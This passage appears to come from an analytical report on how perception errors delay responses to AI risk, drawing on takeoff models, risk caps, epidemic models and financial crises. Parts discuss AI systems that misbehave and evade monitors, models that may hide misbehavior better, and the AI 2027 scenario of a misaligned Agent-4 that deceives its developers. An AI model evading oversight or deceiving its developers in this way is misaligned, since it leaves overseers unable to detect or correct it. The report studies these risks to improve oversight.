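However, when Johnston followed a single version of the audit across successive models, the gap between their scores and a perfect score halved about every four months. The re-audits suggest that part of this improvement may be specific to the kinds of misbehavior that the older audit could find. Someone who looked only at the single-version series could miss this and conclude that misbehavior was disappearing.

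The re-audits are still weak evidence about the size of the gap. Petri scores run from 1 to 10 and do not measure how often a model misbehaves. The AI models that judged the answers also changed from one report to the next, so a stricter judge could explain some of the rise. To estimate the true rate, researchers would need results that level off in tests that resemble the old model's actual work. Johnston therefore recommends that companies keep old models, audit tools and a representative sample of the work the models did.

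### When noticing speeds up development

EleutherAI's model does not include policy decisions. Developers fix documented problems at a constant rate, so observed misbehavior could triple without anyone slowing development or moving more staff to safety. Johnston calculates that the uncooperative share would stay below 10% if, from the start, there were about three times as much monitoring or developers fixed known problems six times as fast.

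A forecaster could add a regulator who acts when observed misbehavior reaches 5%. The true share would be 10% at that point if monitors caught half of the misbehavior, but almost 17% if they caught 30%.

In Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, people respond to what they see by investing. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it will take to get from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, with full automation in 2045. Those figures predate the rapid progress of the past two years.

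In Davidson's model, people start investing much more in AI at "wake-up", the point at which they see its economic potential. In the standard version, this happens when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Investors in the model know the true percentage and respond to it. The model does not represent danger, so nothing in it makes people more careful.

A delay in noticing would give society more time in this model. Suppose AI is three doublings from a critical level of danger when it reaches the trigger, and danger is doubling every 12 months. Once investors notice, new investment cuts the doubling time to six months. Danger then becomes critical 18 months after the trigger if investors notice immediately, and 24 months after it if they notice a year late. A forecaster who models an information delay for regulators but not for investors will therefore be too pessimistic if both groups learn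 from the same evidence.

The date of wake-up also depends on how much computation full automation is assumed to require, which has little to do with investors. Making that requirement 1,000 times as large, while leaving the requirement for 20% automation unchanged, moves wake-up about two and a half years earlier. This happens because the model's code spreads out task difficulty so that the easiest tasks become easier when the hardest become harder. A forecaster who uses this trigger to predict when people will notice AI should check that the prediction is not distorted in the same way.

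In GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, a planner chooses AI investment to maximize a typical household's well-being over time. Continuous optimization replaces the moment of waking up, so the model has no obvious way to represent people noticing something late.

### Secrecy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario rather than a set of equations, but it treats perception in more detail than Davidson's model. It gives insiders, officials and the public different information. The actual danger comes from the internal systems of OpenBrain, a fictional American company. OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March 2027 and releases a smaller version to the public in July. By September it has Agent-4, whose goals are not the ones its developers intended. The public learns this from a leak to the press in October.

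The public therefore judges AI by a weaker, months-old system, and secrecy keeps most outside researchers from checking the newer ones. The four months between Agent-3 and its public version are close to the three and a half months Claude Mythos Preview took to reach the public as Fable 5.

Insiders have better but incomplete evidence. OpenBrain's tests raise warning signs when Agent-4 thinks about topics such as deceiving the company. After the leak, those in charge have to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. They race ahead in one of the scenario's endings and slow down in the other. Both endings start from the same evidence, so a model should represent the difference between them in the response function.

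EleutherAI also tried to reproduce the scenario in its model by sharply raising leakage when Agent-4 arrives, so that 90% of what cooperative systems reproduce is uncooperative. Observed misbehavior rose visibly before evasion caught up, which supports the scenario's assumption that insiders would get some warning. But keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10% would take 30 times as much capacity to detect and fix misbehavior, so people could see the danger clearly and still respond far too weakly.

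The 90% is Johnston's interpretation of a story that gives no such figure, and Johnston says that 80% or 99% would lead to very different results. *AI 2027* is also a single path with two endings. It shows how secrecy could weaken a response, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how often that would happen.

### Regulators who learn about harm

Economists have modeled regulators who start out unsure whether a technology is harmful and update as evidence arrives. In these models, the best policy depends on where the evidence comes from. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, where evidence arrives as time passes, from learning by doing, where evidence comes from using the technology more widely.

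Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's 2024 model has been classified as learning by waiting. Society judges how harmful the technology actually is from evidence that arrives over time, so delay can improve a regulator's information even if few people use the technology. In Joshua Gans's 2025 model, society learns by doing, and the evidence comes from use. A complete ban would then stop people from finding out whether the ban was necessary.

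Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is harmful, and that a harmful one would cause, on average, one visible incident for every ten million months of individual use. If a million people use it for ten months without an incident, Bayes' rule lowers the 20% to about 8%. If nobody uses it for ten months, the lack of incidents is no evidence, and the figure stays at 20%.

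The regulator needs to know how many incidents go unreported. If only half are reported, ten months without a reported incident should lower the 20% only to 13%. A regulator who believed the reporting was complete would lower it to 8% and might relax the rules too soon. A regulator can make this mistake even while updating rationally, because the error is in its assumption about the evidence.

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning and add a company that knows at least as much as the regulator. The company decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and it cannot scale back down. It may go too fast because it keeps more of the gains than society does, or suffers less of the harm.

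The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the company can scale up in each period and changes as the regulator learns. The regulator has no reason to object if the company goes slower than the limit, because a company biased toward speed would hold back only if waiting might reveal something, and society benefits from that caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that both offers this guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

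This result is useful for AI because the guarantee holds however much more the company learns than the regulator. But it does not cover errors in the regulator's own evidence. It assumes that the regulator's beliefs are right on average, even if they are wrong in a particular case, and that the regulator always knows how far the company has scaled up. If a company secretly used a stronger model for three months, it could have exceeded the limit before the regulator applied it.

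### The proposed monthly cap on risk

Unlike a speed limit, which restricts AI development directly, a risk cap restricts the danger that development creates. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes that the government cap the existential risk each leading AI company may create, for example at 1% a month. Independent assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees and would estimate its risk over a specific future period. The government would then take a weighted average of their estimates.

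The AI Futures Project considers this the best of its proposals if governments can do it well, because companies would gain nothing from slowing down in ways that do not reduce risk. But it warns that the system relies on accurate assessors, and that companies would press them for lower estimates. Assessors would also have to estimate risk as a number, which METR's existing risk report on AI companies does not do.

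In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan modeled what such a cap would require. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Stronger AI raises the monthly chance of catastrophe, and safety knowledge lowers it. The regulator promises to keep that chance below a ceiling and to delay every stage of AI development by no more than a year.

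The regulator in this model knows how dangerous each level of capability would be without protection, but not how much protection a month of safety research provides. Third parties can assess the current danger accurately. Li Gan acknowledges that this idealizes the measurement of risk. In the model, perceived danger equals true danger, and development slows as soon as the danger reaches the ceiling.

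The formula for the total risk shows what happens when the assessors are wrong. If the monthly risks add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H).

A company that stays at a cap of 1% a month for a year has H = 0.12, which gives a probability of 11%. If the assessors report only a third of the true danger, the company can reach a true risk of 3% a month while appearing to obey the cap. H then rises to 0.36, and the probability to 30%.

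The table extends this calculation to other errors. The last column applies them to Li Gan's main scenario, in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Three companies share a somewhat looser total cap of 4.9% a month.

| Assessors' estimate | True monthly risk under a 1% cap | Risk after a year at the cap | Month when the scenario's cap takes effect |
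|---|---|---|---|
| Three times too high | 0.33% | 4% | 8.6 |
| Accurate | 1% | 11% | 13.1 |
| One-third of the true risk | 3% | 30% | 15.7 |
| One-tenth of the true risk | 10% | 70% | 17.3 |

The annual figures are for a company that uses its full allowance every month. A company whose danger started low and rose later would create less risk.

Understating the risk threefold delays the scenario's cap by only 2.6 months, but the companies would already be in the most dangerous period before the cap restrained them, because three-quarters of the danger on the full-speed path comes after month 15.1. Overstating the risk threefold makes the cap take effect 4.5 months early, which gives up some of AI's benefits and uses up part of the permitted delay.

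The same error could also make the regulator's two promises impossible to keep. Li Gan calculates that no policy can keep both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the main scenario. If the most advanced AI were three times as dangerous as the regulator believed, that threshold would rise to about 73%. A regulator who was sure that productivity was at least 60% could conclude from the original threshold that both promises could be kept, but if productivity was below 73%, no policy could keep both.

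Meeting the 57% minimum does not guarantee success, because the calculation assumes that all computing power can go to safety research, while companies need some of it to develop AI. Li Gan found a workable policy that starts with a year of safety research and then resumes development, but it requires productivity of at least 69% in the main scenario.

The choice of assessors could matter too. If two assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.3% and a third puts it at 2.4%, their equally weighted average is 1%. Replacing the third with someone who agreed with the other two would let the company more than triple its risk before reaching the cap.

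A government could avoid measuring danger by regulating computing power. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that companies could be required to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Inspectors would need to check how companies used their computers, but would not have to estimate the probability of catastrophe. In Li Gan's model, such a rule fixes the pace of development, while the risk varies with the productivity of safety research. The rule is less vulnerable to bad risk estimates, but it does not adjust when the danger turns out to be greater than expected.

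### The perception errors these models leave out

| Model | What is true | What people observe | What triggers a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Uncooperative share of AI labor | The part that monitors cover | Developers fix documented problems, but there is no policy response |
| Davidson | Share of cognitive tasks AI can automate | The true share | Investment rises at 6% automation |
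| *AI 2027* | Capabilities and goals of secret internal systems | Older public systems, a leak and incomplete internal tests | Leaders decide whether to slow down after the leak |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Harm from the technology | Evidence that arrives with time | The regulator's revised belief |
| Gans | Harm from the technology | Evidence from use | The regulator's revised belief |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Whether the technology is good or bad | Evidence from time and use, and the exact scale of the technology | The regulator's revised belief changes the speed limit |
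| Li Gan | Monthly chance of catastrophe | The true chance | Development slows when danger reaches the cap |

These models are much better at representing missing evidence than misleading evidence. EleutherAI's monitors overlook misbehavior but never flag a cooperative system by mistake, and Li Gan's assessors make no errors. A forecaster could not use either model to test whether lowering a trigger threshold would cause too many false alarms.

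None of these models includes an audience that loses interest or gets used to repeated incidents. Regulators in the learning models may pay less attention to old evidence, but this is because they have already taken it into account. *AI 2027* distinguishes the public from officials and insiders, and Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish the company from the regulator. The other models largely omit such distinctions, so they cannot represent a danger that a company's staff understand but a legislature does not.

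EleutherAI's observed share also leaves out errors from poor elicitation and faulty benchmarks. In Davidson's model, investors know exactly how many tasks AI can automate, whereas real investors have to judge from benchmarks, sales and their own experience.

The most serious omission for a risk cap is an error that all the assessors share, because averaging cannot remove it and the cap then allows extra risk. EleutherAI's observed share roughly indicates how large this error could be. Suppose the danger is proportional to misbehavior and assessors count only what monitors catch. If monitors catch half, a 1% monthly cap allows an actual risk of 2% a month, or 21% over a year at the cap. If they catch 30%, the actual risk is 3.3% a month and 33% over a year. Assessors could correct their estimates if they knew the observed share, but re-auditing older models would reveal it only after a delay,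 and newer models might be better at hiding misbehavior.

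## Evidence from epidemic and financial models

Nobody can yet check whether adding perception errors to an AI risk model makes its forecasts more accurate. Epidemiologists and financial economists have enough data to try a similar check on their own models, including daily COVID-19 death counts for every US state and two centuries of stock prices.

### How delayed awareness produces plateaus and waves

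A standard epidemic model divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, or removed by recovery or death. If nobody changes their behavior, infections rise to a single peak and fall once enough people are immune. In spring 2020, however, COVID-19 deaths in many US states rose quickly and then declined slowly or stayed high.

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, explained this with a model in which people reduce contact as deaths rise. The share of the population that catches the virus each day is

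βSI / (1 + (δ/δc)^k).

S and I are the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, and β (beta) is the transmission rate when nobody takes precautions. The daily death rate, δ (delta), determines how much danger people perceive. People cut transmission in half when the death rate reaches δc, and k sets how sharply they react around that level.

Infections level off when each infectious person infects one other. Let R₀ be the number that person would infect if nobody took precautions and everyone were susceptible (it is unrelated to R(t), true danger). While most people are still susceptible, deaths settle near

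δ = δc(R₀ − 1)^(1/k).

In a population of 10 million with R₀ = 3 and k = 2, where people halve transmission at 50 deaths a day, deaths level off at about 71 a day, because people go out more when deaths fall below that number and less when deaths rise above it. The plateau can last for years. If the virus kills 1% of those infected, 71 deaths a day means about 7,100 infections a day. At that rate, it would take more than two and a half years to infect two-thirds of the population, which is enough for immunity alone to stop the growth.

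Under-reporting raises the plateau in daily deaths. If officials count only half the deaths, people react to half the danger, and true deaths level off at 141 a day. Early case counts could be much further off. *Lessons for preparedness and reasons for concern from the early COVID-19 epidemic* used infected travelers detected abroad to estimate that Iran had about 46,000 cases in late February 2020, more than 100 times the official count. The estimate relied on eight travelers, so its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 to almost 97,000.

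Waves appear when deaths lag well behind infections. Weitz and colleagues added a hospital stay before death, averaging 7 to 28 days, which acts like the adjustment time in the earlier equation for gradual updating. Early in the epidemic, infections double about every 3.6 days, so with a 28-day stay, daily deaths are only 16% of what they would be without it. People therefore keep meeting until infections are far above the plateau. Deaths keep rising after infections start to fall, and people stay cautious long enough to push infections well below the plateau. Once deaths drop, people relax and another wave begins. Longer hospital stays produced larger waves in the model.

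Repeated waves don't prove that people are reacting to deaths. The model in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026), which includes births and deaths from other causes, still produced waves without awareness. Awareness made the waves longer and slower to fade, and lowered the long-run share of people infected from 5.8% to 1.6%.

### Declining adherence

Weitz and colleagues compared their model with deaths and Google mobility data from 17 US states. If people respond only to current deaths, they should go out least when deaths peak. But in most of the states, people started going out more before the peak. The exceptions were Washington and, less clearly, New York.

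The researchers reproduced this pattern by adding fatigue to the model, so that mobility drifts back to normal as total deaths accumulate. The match was best when people also made each contact safer, for example by wearing masks. *Intervention Fatigue is the Primary Cause of Strong Secondary Waves* (Rypdal, Bianchi and Rypdal, 2020) likewise attributed Europe's second wave that fall mainly to fatigue.

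Something other than fatigue could also explain the early rise in mobility. Infections peak before deaths do, so people who followed case counts had a reason to relax sooner. Mobility data also show only where people went, not how careful they were there.

People may also be unable to stand another month at home even when they know the virus is as dangerous as ever, so this fatigue belongs in the response function.

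### Forecasts with and without a behavioral response

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began collecting COVID-19 forecasts from research groups. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) analyzed 490,210 of these forecasts from 61 models. The forecasts covered 57 locations over almost a year and predicted weekly deaths 1 to 20 weeks ahead. The paper measured error as the absolute difference between predicted and actual deaths, divided by population.

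They found only one model in the collection in which restrictions depended on the course of the epidemic. It turned them on or off when projected deaths crossed 8 per million people a day. To find out how much such a response matters, Rahmandad and colleagues built a simple model of their own, in which the transmission rate is

β = β₀w / (1 + αP)^γ.

Here β₀ is the transmission rate without precautions, w is the effect of the weather, and α and γ set how strongly people react to the perceived risk of death, P. Perceived risk adjusts gradually to the death rate, with separate adjustment times for rising and falling deaths, since people may adopt precautions faster than they abandon them.

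Versions of the model with and without the behavioral response forecast deaths in 53 states and territories from 46 start dates, using only the deaths and cases reported by each date. This gave 46,116 comparisons with actual deaths for each version. The version with the response beat the median of all the groups' forecasts, which is usually hard to beat, and ranked second for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. The version without it did much worse than the median and worse than most of the individual CDC models. The behavioral response made more difference than any other feature tested.

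This is strong evidence that people's reactions matter for a forecast, but the 46,116 comparisons amount to far fewer independent tests, because the epidemic rose and fell in many states together. Rahmandad and colleagues also built the model after the fact, so hindsight may have helped them. Their forecasts stop in March 2021, before vaccines and new variants had greatly changed the course of the pandemic.

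A forecast that repeated the latest death count beat many of the CDC models. Behavior may explain this too. If people relax when deaths are low and take precautions when deaths are high, each infected person will infect about one other on average, and next month's deaths will be similar to this month's. The best models beat this constant forecast at every horizon, but their lead stopped growing after 12 weeks.

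Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, using hospital data from four states. They used 120 days of data to forecast the next 60 and 90 days. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in infected people per 10,000 residents.

| State | 60 days, with behavior | 60 days, without | 90 days, with behavior | 90 days, without |
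|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 9.8 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 24.4 |
| Arizona | 5.1 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 26.7 |
| California | 3.9 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 16.3 |
| Colorado | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Including behavior reduced the error by 31% to 56% in Texas, Arizona and California, where the plain model predicted a rapid decline and missed the next wave. It made little difference in Colorado, where seasonal changes in transmission were enough to produce a wave. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of including behavior, because the behavioral model had four behavioral parameters fitted to each state's data, while the plain model assumed that nobody took any precautions. A model with a fixed level of caution would have been a stronger baseline.

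It is also hard to tell which account of behavior is right. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) tested three models on the first wave in nine places, mostly large cities. Each model forecast weekly deaths over four weeks, and its score was worse if the predicted ranges were too wide or missed the outcome. A score below 1 beats the constant forecast. A model that used mobility data had a median score of 0.67, and one that inferred people's caution from reported deaths scored 0.64. The third, which reduced transmission directly as deaths rose, scored 0.83.

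The mobility model and the model that inferred caution fitted past deaths in Santiago, Chile, almost equally well. But their estimates of how contagious the virus was differed widely, with an R₀ of 4.2 in the mobility model and 1.9 in the other. A good fit therefore does not show that a model has the right explanation.

Most studies that model how behavior responds to an epidemic still don't compare their forecasts with what actually happened. In a 2024 review of such models for COVID-19, cited by Hong and colleagues, only 25% of the studies had done so.

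### Perceived and actual risk in finance

In an epidemic, perceived danger usually follows true danger after a delay, but in finance the two can move in opposite directions. *Perceived and actual risk* (Danielsson, 2022) defines perceived risk as the risk that models predict, and actual risk as the underlying risk in the system. Most risk models rely on volatility, or how much prices have moved recently. As a bubble grows, prices climb steadily and perceived risk falls, although a crash is becoming more dangerous. When the bubble bursts, prices swing wildly and perceived risk jumps, just as actual risk is falling.

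A rule based on measured risk therefore relaxes at the wrong time. Banks often limit their trading by value at risk, a loss they should exceed only rarely, such as on 1% of days. Suppose a bank must keep its value at risk below its capital of $100 million, and daily returns follow a normal distribution. If volatility, the standard deviation of those returns, is 1%, the bank can hold about $4.3 billion of assets. When volatility halves during a bubble, the limit rises to $8.6 billion. When volatility jumps to 3% in a crash, the limit falls to $1.4 billion, and the bank must sell into a falling market.

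Danielsson traces the distinction to *Endogenous Extreme Events and the Dual Role of Prices* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011), which studied how trading rules can turn ordinary shocks into extreme events. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) presents a formal model of banks with a value-at-risk limit. The banks are indifferent to risk, so any cautious behavior comes from the limit. When they have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks and keep volatility below the level that outside events alone would cause. After losses, the limit forces them to sell, which lowers prices and raises volatility, so they have to sell again.

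The banks in this model know the current volatility exactly. Low volatility still makes extreme losses more likely, because it lets the banks take larger positions.

In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested the idea on real crises, using data on 259 banking crises and stock prices from 60 countries, going back to 1800 for the United States and Britain. They compared each year's volatility with the country's earlier trend. Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted crises, including in data that the researchers had not used to fit the model, but the level of volatility did not. The effect was largest after five calm years. More limited data from recent decades showed that lending and bank leverage also grew after calm periods, as the theory predicts.

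*Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) reports that low volatility would identify the riskier year 76% of the time when comparing a year that led to a crisis with one that did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Most alarms would still be false, because crises are rare. A typical OECD country has a banking crisis once every 37 years, which is a 2.7% chance per year. Suppose an alarm catches 70% of crises and also goes off in 30% of other years, which is compatible with a score of 76%. The chance of a crisis after an alarm would then be only about 6%.

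The crisis data support Danielsson's account, but they do not show that perceived and actual risk always move in opposite directions, since nobody can observe actual risk. Cheap credit might also explain both the calm markets and the reckless lending. The crisis research is less direct evidence that modeling perception improves forecasts, because it tested a warning sign, whereas the COVID-19 studies compared forecasts with and without a behavioral response.

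### What carries over to AI

The COVID-19 results are a good reason to include people's reactions in AI forecasts, which often look years ahead, but they are a much weaker guide to how large those reactions will be. Rahmandad and colleagues could estimate α, γ and the adjustment times because each state reported deaths every day and people repeatedly adjusted their behavior. They concluded that reliable comparisons between models need thousands of data points. An AI catastrophe might produce none until it is too late.

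A long period without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were the same every year, ten years without a catastrophe would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with an annual risk as high as 26%. Danielsson and colleagues could pool data from 60 countries to study rare banking crises, but there is only one world in which to observe a global AI catastrophe. They also warn that anyone can find an indicator that would have predicted a single known crisis. A model tuned to the reaction to the Hugging Face breach would have the same problem.

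When people stay home during an epidemic, infections fall within weeks, and people who reacted too late to one wave can react sooner to the next. Restrictions on AI, by contrast, may slow the growth of danger without reducing the danger that already exists, so a society that responds too late might not be able to try again.

Forecasters could still test perception models on more frequent AI events. Each quarter, they could predict how many companies will delay a release or how many governments will adopt new rules after cyber incidents. They would do this with and without an information delay in the model, and compare both predictions with a forecast of no change. They would also need to survey decision-makers about their beliefs, to tell whether they recognized the danger late or were reluctant to act on it. A model that predicts reactions to ordinary break-ins might still fail for a much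 larger disaster.

The financial evidence suggests caution about rules based on the number of recent incidents. A company that cut its monitoring after every quiet quarter would make the same mistake as a bank that borrows more because markets are calm. Danielsson and colleagues recommend watching the causes of a crisis, such as excessive risk-taking, instead of waiting for volatility to rise. An AI regulator could similarly track how many AI agents have internet access, what permissions they have and how much AI research they do without supervision.

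Perceived danger can also rise as AI becomes more dangerous. In 2026, AI capability and public alarm rose together after the Hugging Face breach. A forecaster should therefore also run the model with perceived danger following actual danger after a delay, as it did in the epidemic.

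## A worked forecast that combines the gaps

A regulator may face several perception errors at once, and the small forecast below shows how they combine. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic clear, not estimates.

True danger doubles every four months and becomes critical at R = 1. The regulator responds when perceived danger reaches 0.25. That is two doublings below the critical level, so with perfect perception the response starts eight months before danger becomes critical. Now add three errors:

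| Error | Warning time lost |
|---|---|
| The regulator learns about new systems after two months of internal use (L = 2) | 2 months |
| Tests show half of the true danger (m = 1/2) | 4 months |
| The regulator updates gradually (τ = 3 months) | 2.4 months |

The losses add up to 8.4 months, so the response starts about 0.4 months after danger becomes critical. No single error or pair of errors would have used up the warning time.

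The losses add because each error multiplies perceived danger by a constant. The lag leaves 71% of the true danger, the tests leave half of that, and gradual updating leaves 66% of what remains. On the critical date the regulator therefore perceives a danger of 0.23, just short of the trigger. In symbols, with growth rate g,

P(t) = R(t) × e^(−gL) × m × 1/(1 + gτ).

Taking logarithms and dividing by g turns this product into a sum of delays:

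total delay = L + ln(1 + gτ)/g + T × log₂(1/m),

where T is the doubling time. If the trigger is θ, the warning time is T × log₂(1/θ) minus the total delay.

Adding the errors works only while danger grows steadily and the errors occur in sequence. A press leak could break that sequence by letting the regulator skip the first delay. The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same delay under two inputs.

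### Changing one input at a time

| Change to the example | When the response starts | True danger at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 months late | 1.07 |
| Danger doubles every 2 months | 2.1 months late | 2.0 |
| Danger doubles every 8 months | 3.3 months before the critical date | 0.75 |
| Tests overstate danger twofold (m = 2) | 7.6 months before | 0.27 |
| Habituation doubles the trigger to 0.5 | 4.4 months late | 2.15 |

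If danger doubles every two months, even perfect perception gives only four months of warning, and the internal lag still uses up two of them. With the other inputs unchanged, the response arrives before the critical date only if danger takes longer than about four and a half months to double.

When tests overstate danger twofold, the regulator responds close to the planned date because the exaggeration almost cancels the two delays. Removing the delays without fixing the tests would then make the regulator respond 12 months before the critical date, four months earlier than planned.

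### Which inputs have published estimates

| Input | Value in the example | Published estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of danger | 4 months | None for danger; 1.6 to 8 months for the length of tasks AI can complete |
| Internal lag, L | 2 months | One general estimate of 2 months; longer in several individual cases |
| Test bias, m | 1/2 | None for danger; two versions of one capability test imply 0.64 to 2.4 |
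| Adjustment time, τ | 3 months | None for AI regulators |
| Trigger and critical level | 0.25 and 1 | None on a common scale |
| Effect of habituation on the trigger | Doubles it | None |

The doubling time has the most data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives its 131-day figure a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and finds a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. In the worked forecast, that revision alone would cut the warning time from 3.3 months to 0.2. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

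The evidence for a two-month doubling time is weaker. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which covers tasks from the wider labor market, finds doubling times of 2.7 months on one measure and 2.4 and 1.6 on others. But it warns that such figures can mislead, because if AI's success rate hardly falls as tasks get longer, a tiny improvement at every length looks like a huge increase in the length AI can handle. METR's assessment of Anthropic is another reason to include the fast case. According to Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant.

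The two-month figure for the internal lag comes from the America First Policy Institute. A commenter on the forum post *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* used remarks by Dario Amodei to estimate that Anthropic had kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet internal for two, five, six or nine months, depending on which version Amodei meant and when it was trained. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company might never release a model, in which case outsiders would learn nothing by waiting for its release.

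The lag also depends on which source a decision-maker follows. METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May 2026, 73 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version. This delay matters because people act on the chart. Fithian writes that the chart helped build support for slowing AI down even before the subject reached the front pages in summer 2026.

METR's revision of its tests gives a rough idea of how large a test bias can be. When METR rescored the same models on its new set of tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. If the new figures are right, the old test overstated GPT-4's ability by a factor of 2.4 and understated GPT-5's by 36%. With danger doubling every four months, the first error would start a response five months early, and the second would start it two and a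 half months late. Both versions of the test could share other errors, though, and neither measures danger.

Nobody seems to have estimated τ for officials who deal with AI. Cotra's low forecast of time horizons suggests that even a specialist can adjust too little to a faster trend, but we can't estimate a legislature's adjustment time from one forecast.

The trigger is partly a policy choice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use models of how harm could occur to find the capability at which risk would exceed that level. It acknowledges that comprehensive models are extremely difficult to build.

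### From ranges to a probability

Because the inputs are so uncertain, a single response date is misleading. A forecaster can give each input a range of values, draw one value from each range, calculate the warning time, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws with a negative warning time is the probability of responding too late.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a distribution rather than a fixed value for one of these inputs, the growth rate of time horizons. The distribution is log-normal and based on METR's data, with a range equivalent to doubling times of about 3.5 to 5.3 months.

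A small version needs no computer. Suppose each input has three equally likely values:

- doubling time: 2, 4 or 8 months
- internal lag: 1, 2 or 4 months
- share of danger that tests show: all, half or a quarter
- adjustment time: 1, 3 or 6 months

If the inputs are independent, these make 81 equally likely combinations. The response comes too late in 49 of them (60%). If restrictions need three months to take effect, the response has to start at least three months before the critical date. It misses that deadline in 62 combinations (77%).

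These probabilities depend heavily on what the forecaster believes about the tests. If tests were equally likely to show half the danger, all of it or twice as much, the response would come too late in only 24 combinations, or 30%. A forecaster who reports the 60% figure should also report the assumption that tests never overstate the danger.

The three months may be optimistic. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to cut the danger from the most advanced AI by a factor of about 57 to bring it under the ceiling. That takes at least 17.2 months at the productivity the scenario assumes, even with all of a company's computing power, and none of the 81 combinations gives that much warning. A government that could halt development would not need to finish the research before the critical date, but one that could only slow development might.

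### When errors occur together

Suppose each of the three errors in the original example has a 30% chance of occurring, and perception is otherwise perfect. The response is late only if all three occur. The probability of that is 2.7% (0.3³) if the errors are independent and 30% if they always occur together. The average warning time is about five and a half months in both cases, so a forecaster who reported only the average would miss an elevenfold difference in the risk of a late response.

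With independent inputs, the response is more than seven months late in three of the 81 combinations, or 4%. If the worst values of all the inputs always occurred together, the probability of such a delay would be one in three. With every input at its worst value, true danger would be 12 times the critical level when the response began.

Faster progress could cause several errors at once. Bova and colleagues point out that when companies gain money and computing power more quickly, evaluators have less time to build tests for the next models. They also describe motivated reasoning, in which people dismiss early warnings as false positives and then work to justify the dismissal. They consider this common when deadlines are tight. Fast progress could therefore lower m and raise τ while shortening the doubling time.

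A forecaster can represent this by choosing the speed of progress first and then drawing the other inputs from ranges that depend on it. Nobody has measured how strongly these errors are correlated, so the forecaster should run the model once with independent errors and once with strongly correlated ones.

### Comparing remedies

Each remedy changes one input, so the formula gives its value in months of warning. The sizes of the improvements are illustrative.

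| Remedy | Change to the input | Gain if danger doubles every 4 months | Gain if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier disclosure | L falls from 2 months to 1 | 1.0 month | 1.0 month |
| Stronger elicitation | m rises from 1/2 to 3/4 | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
| Faster reporting to decision-makers | τ falls from 3 months to 1 | 1.5 months | 1.2 months |
| First three together | All of the above | 4.8 months | 3.4 months |
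| Lower threshold | Trigger falls from 0.25 to 0.125 | 4.0 months | 2.0 months |

At the original pace, the response starts 0.4 months after the critical date without the first three remedies and 4.4 months before it with all three. With a two-month doubling time, the three remedies still make the response start 1.3 months early, whereas halving the threshold leaves it a couple of days late.

Earlier disclosure can gain at most two months in this example, because the whole lag is two months. The America First Policy Institute suggests monthly reports on internal models, which would roughly produce the one-month lag in the table if companies reported accurately and officials read the reports promptly.

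In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, danger rises by one unit per step, and a test suite with four times the detection rate cuts the average delay in noticing a crossed threshold from 1.5 steps to 0.5. If each step were a doubling that took four months, the better tests would shorten the average delay by four months. These averages leave out crossings that the tests never detect, so a forecaster has to add those separately.

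Remedies can also interfere with one another, as with the release delays that *Beware delaying public deployment* criticizes. If a cautious regulator delayed public releases by two months and had no other source of information, L would rise from 2 to 4 months, which would more than cancel the gain from faster reporting. The regulator could avoid this by requiring disclosure as soon as internal use begins.

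### What a lower threshold costs

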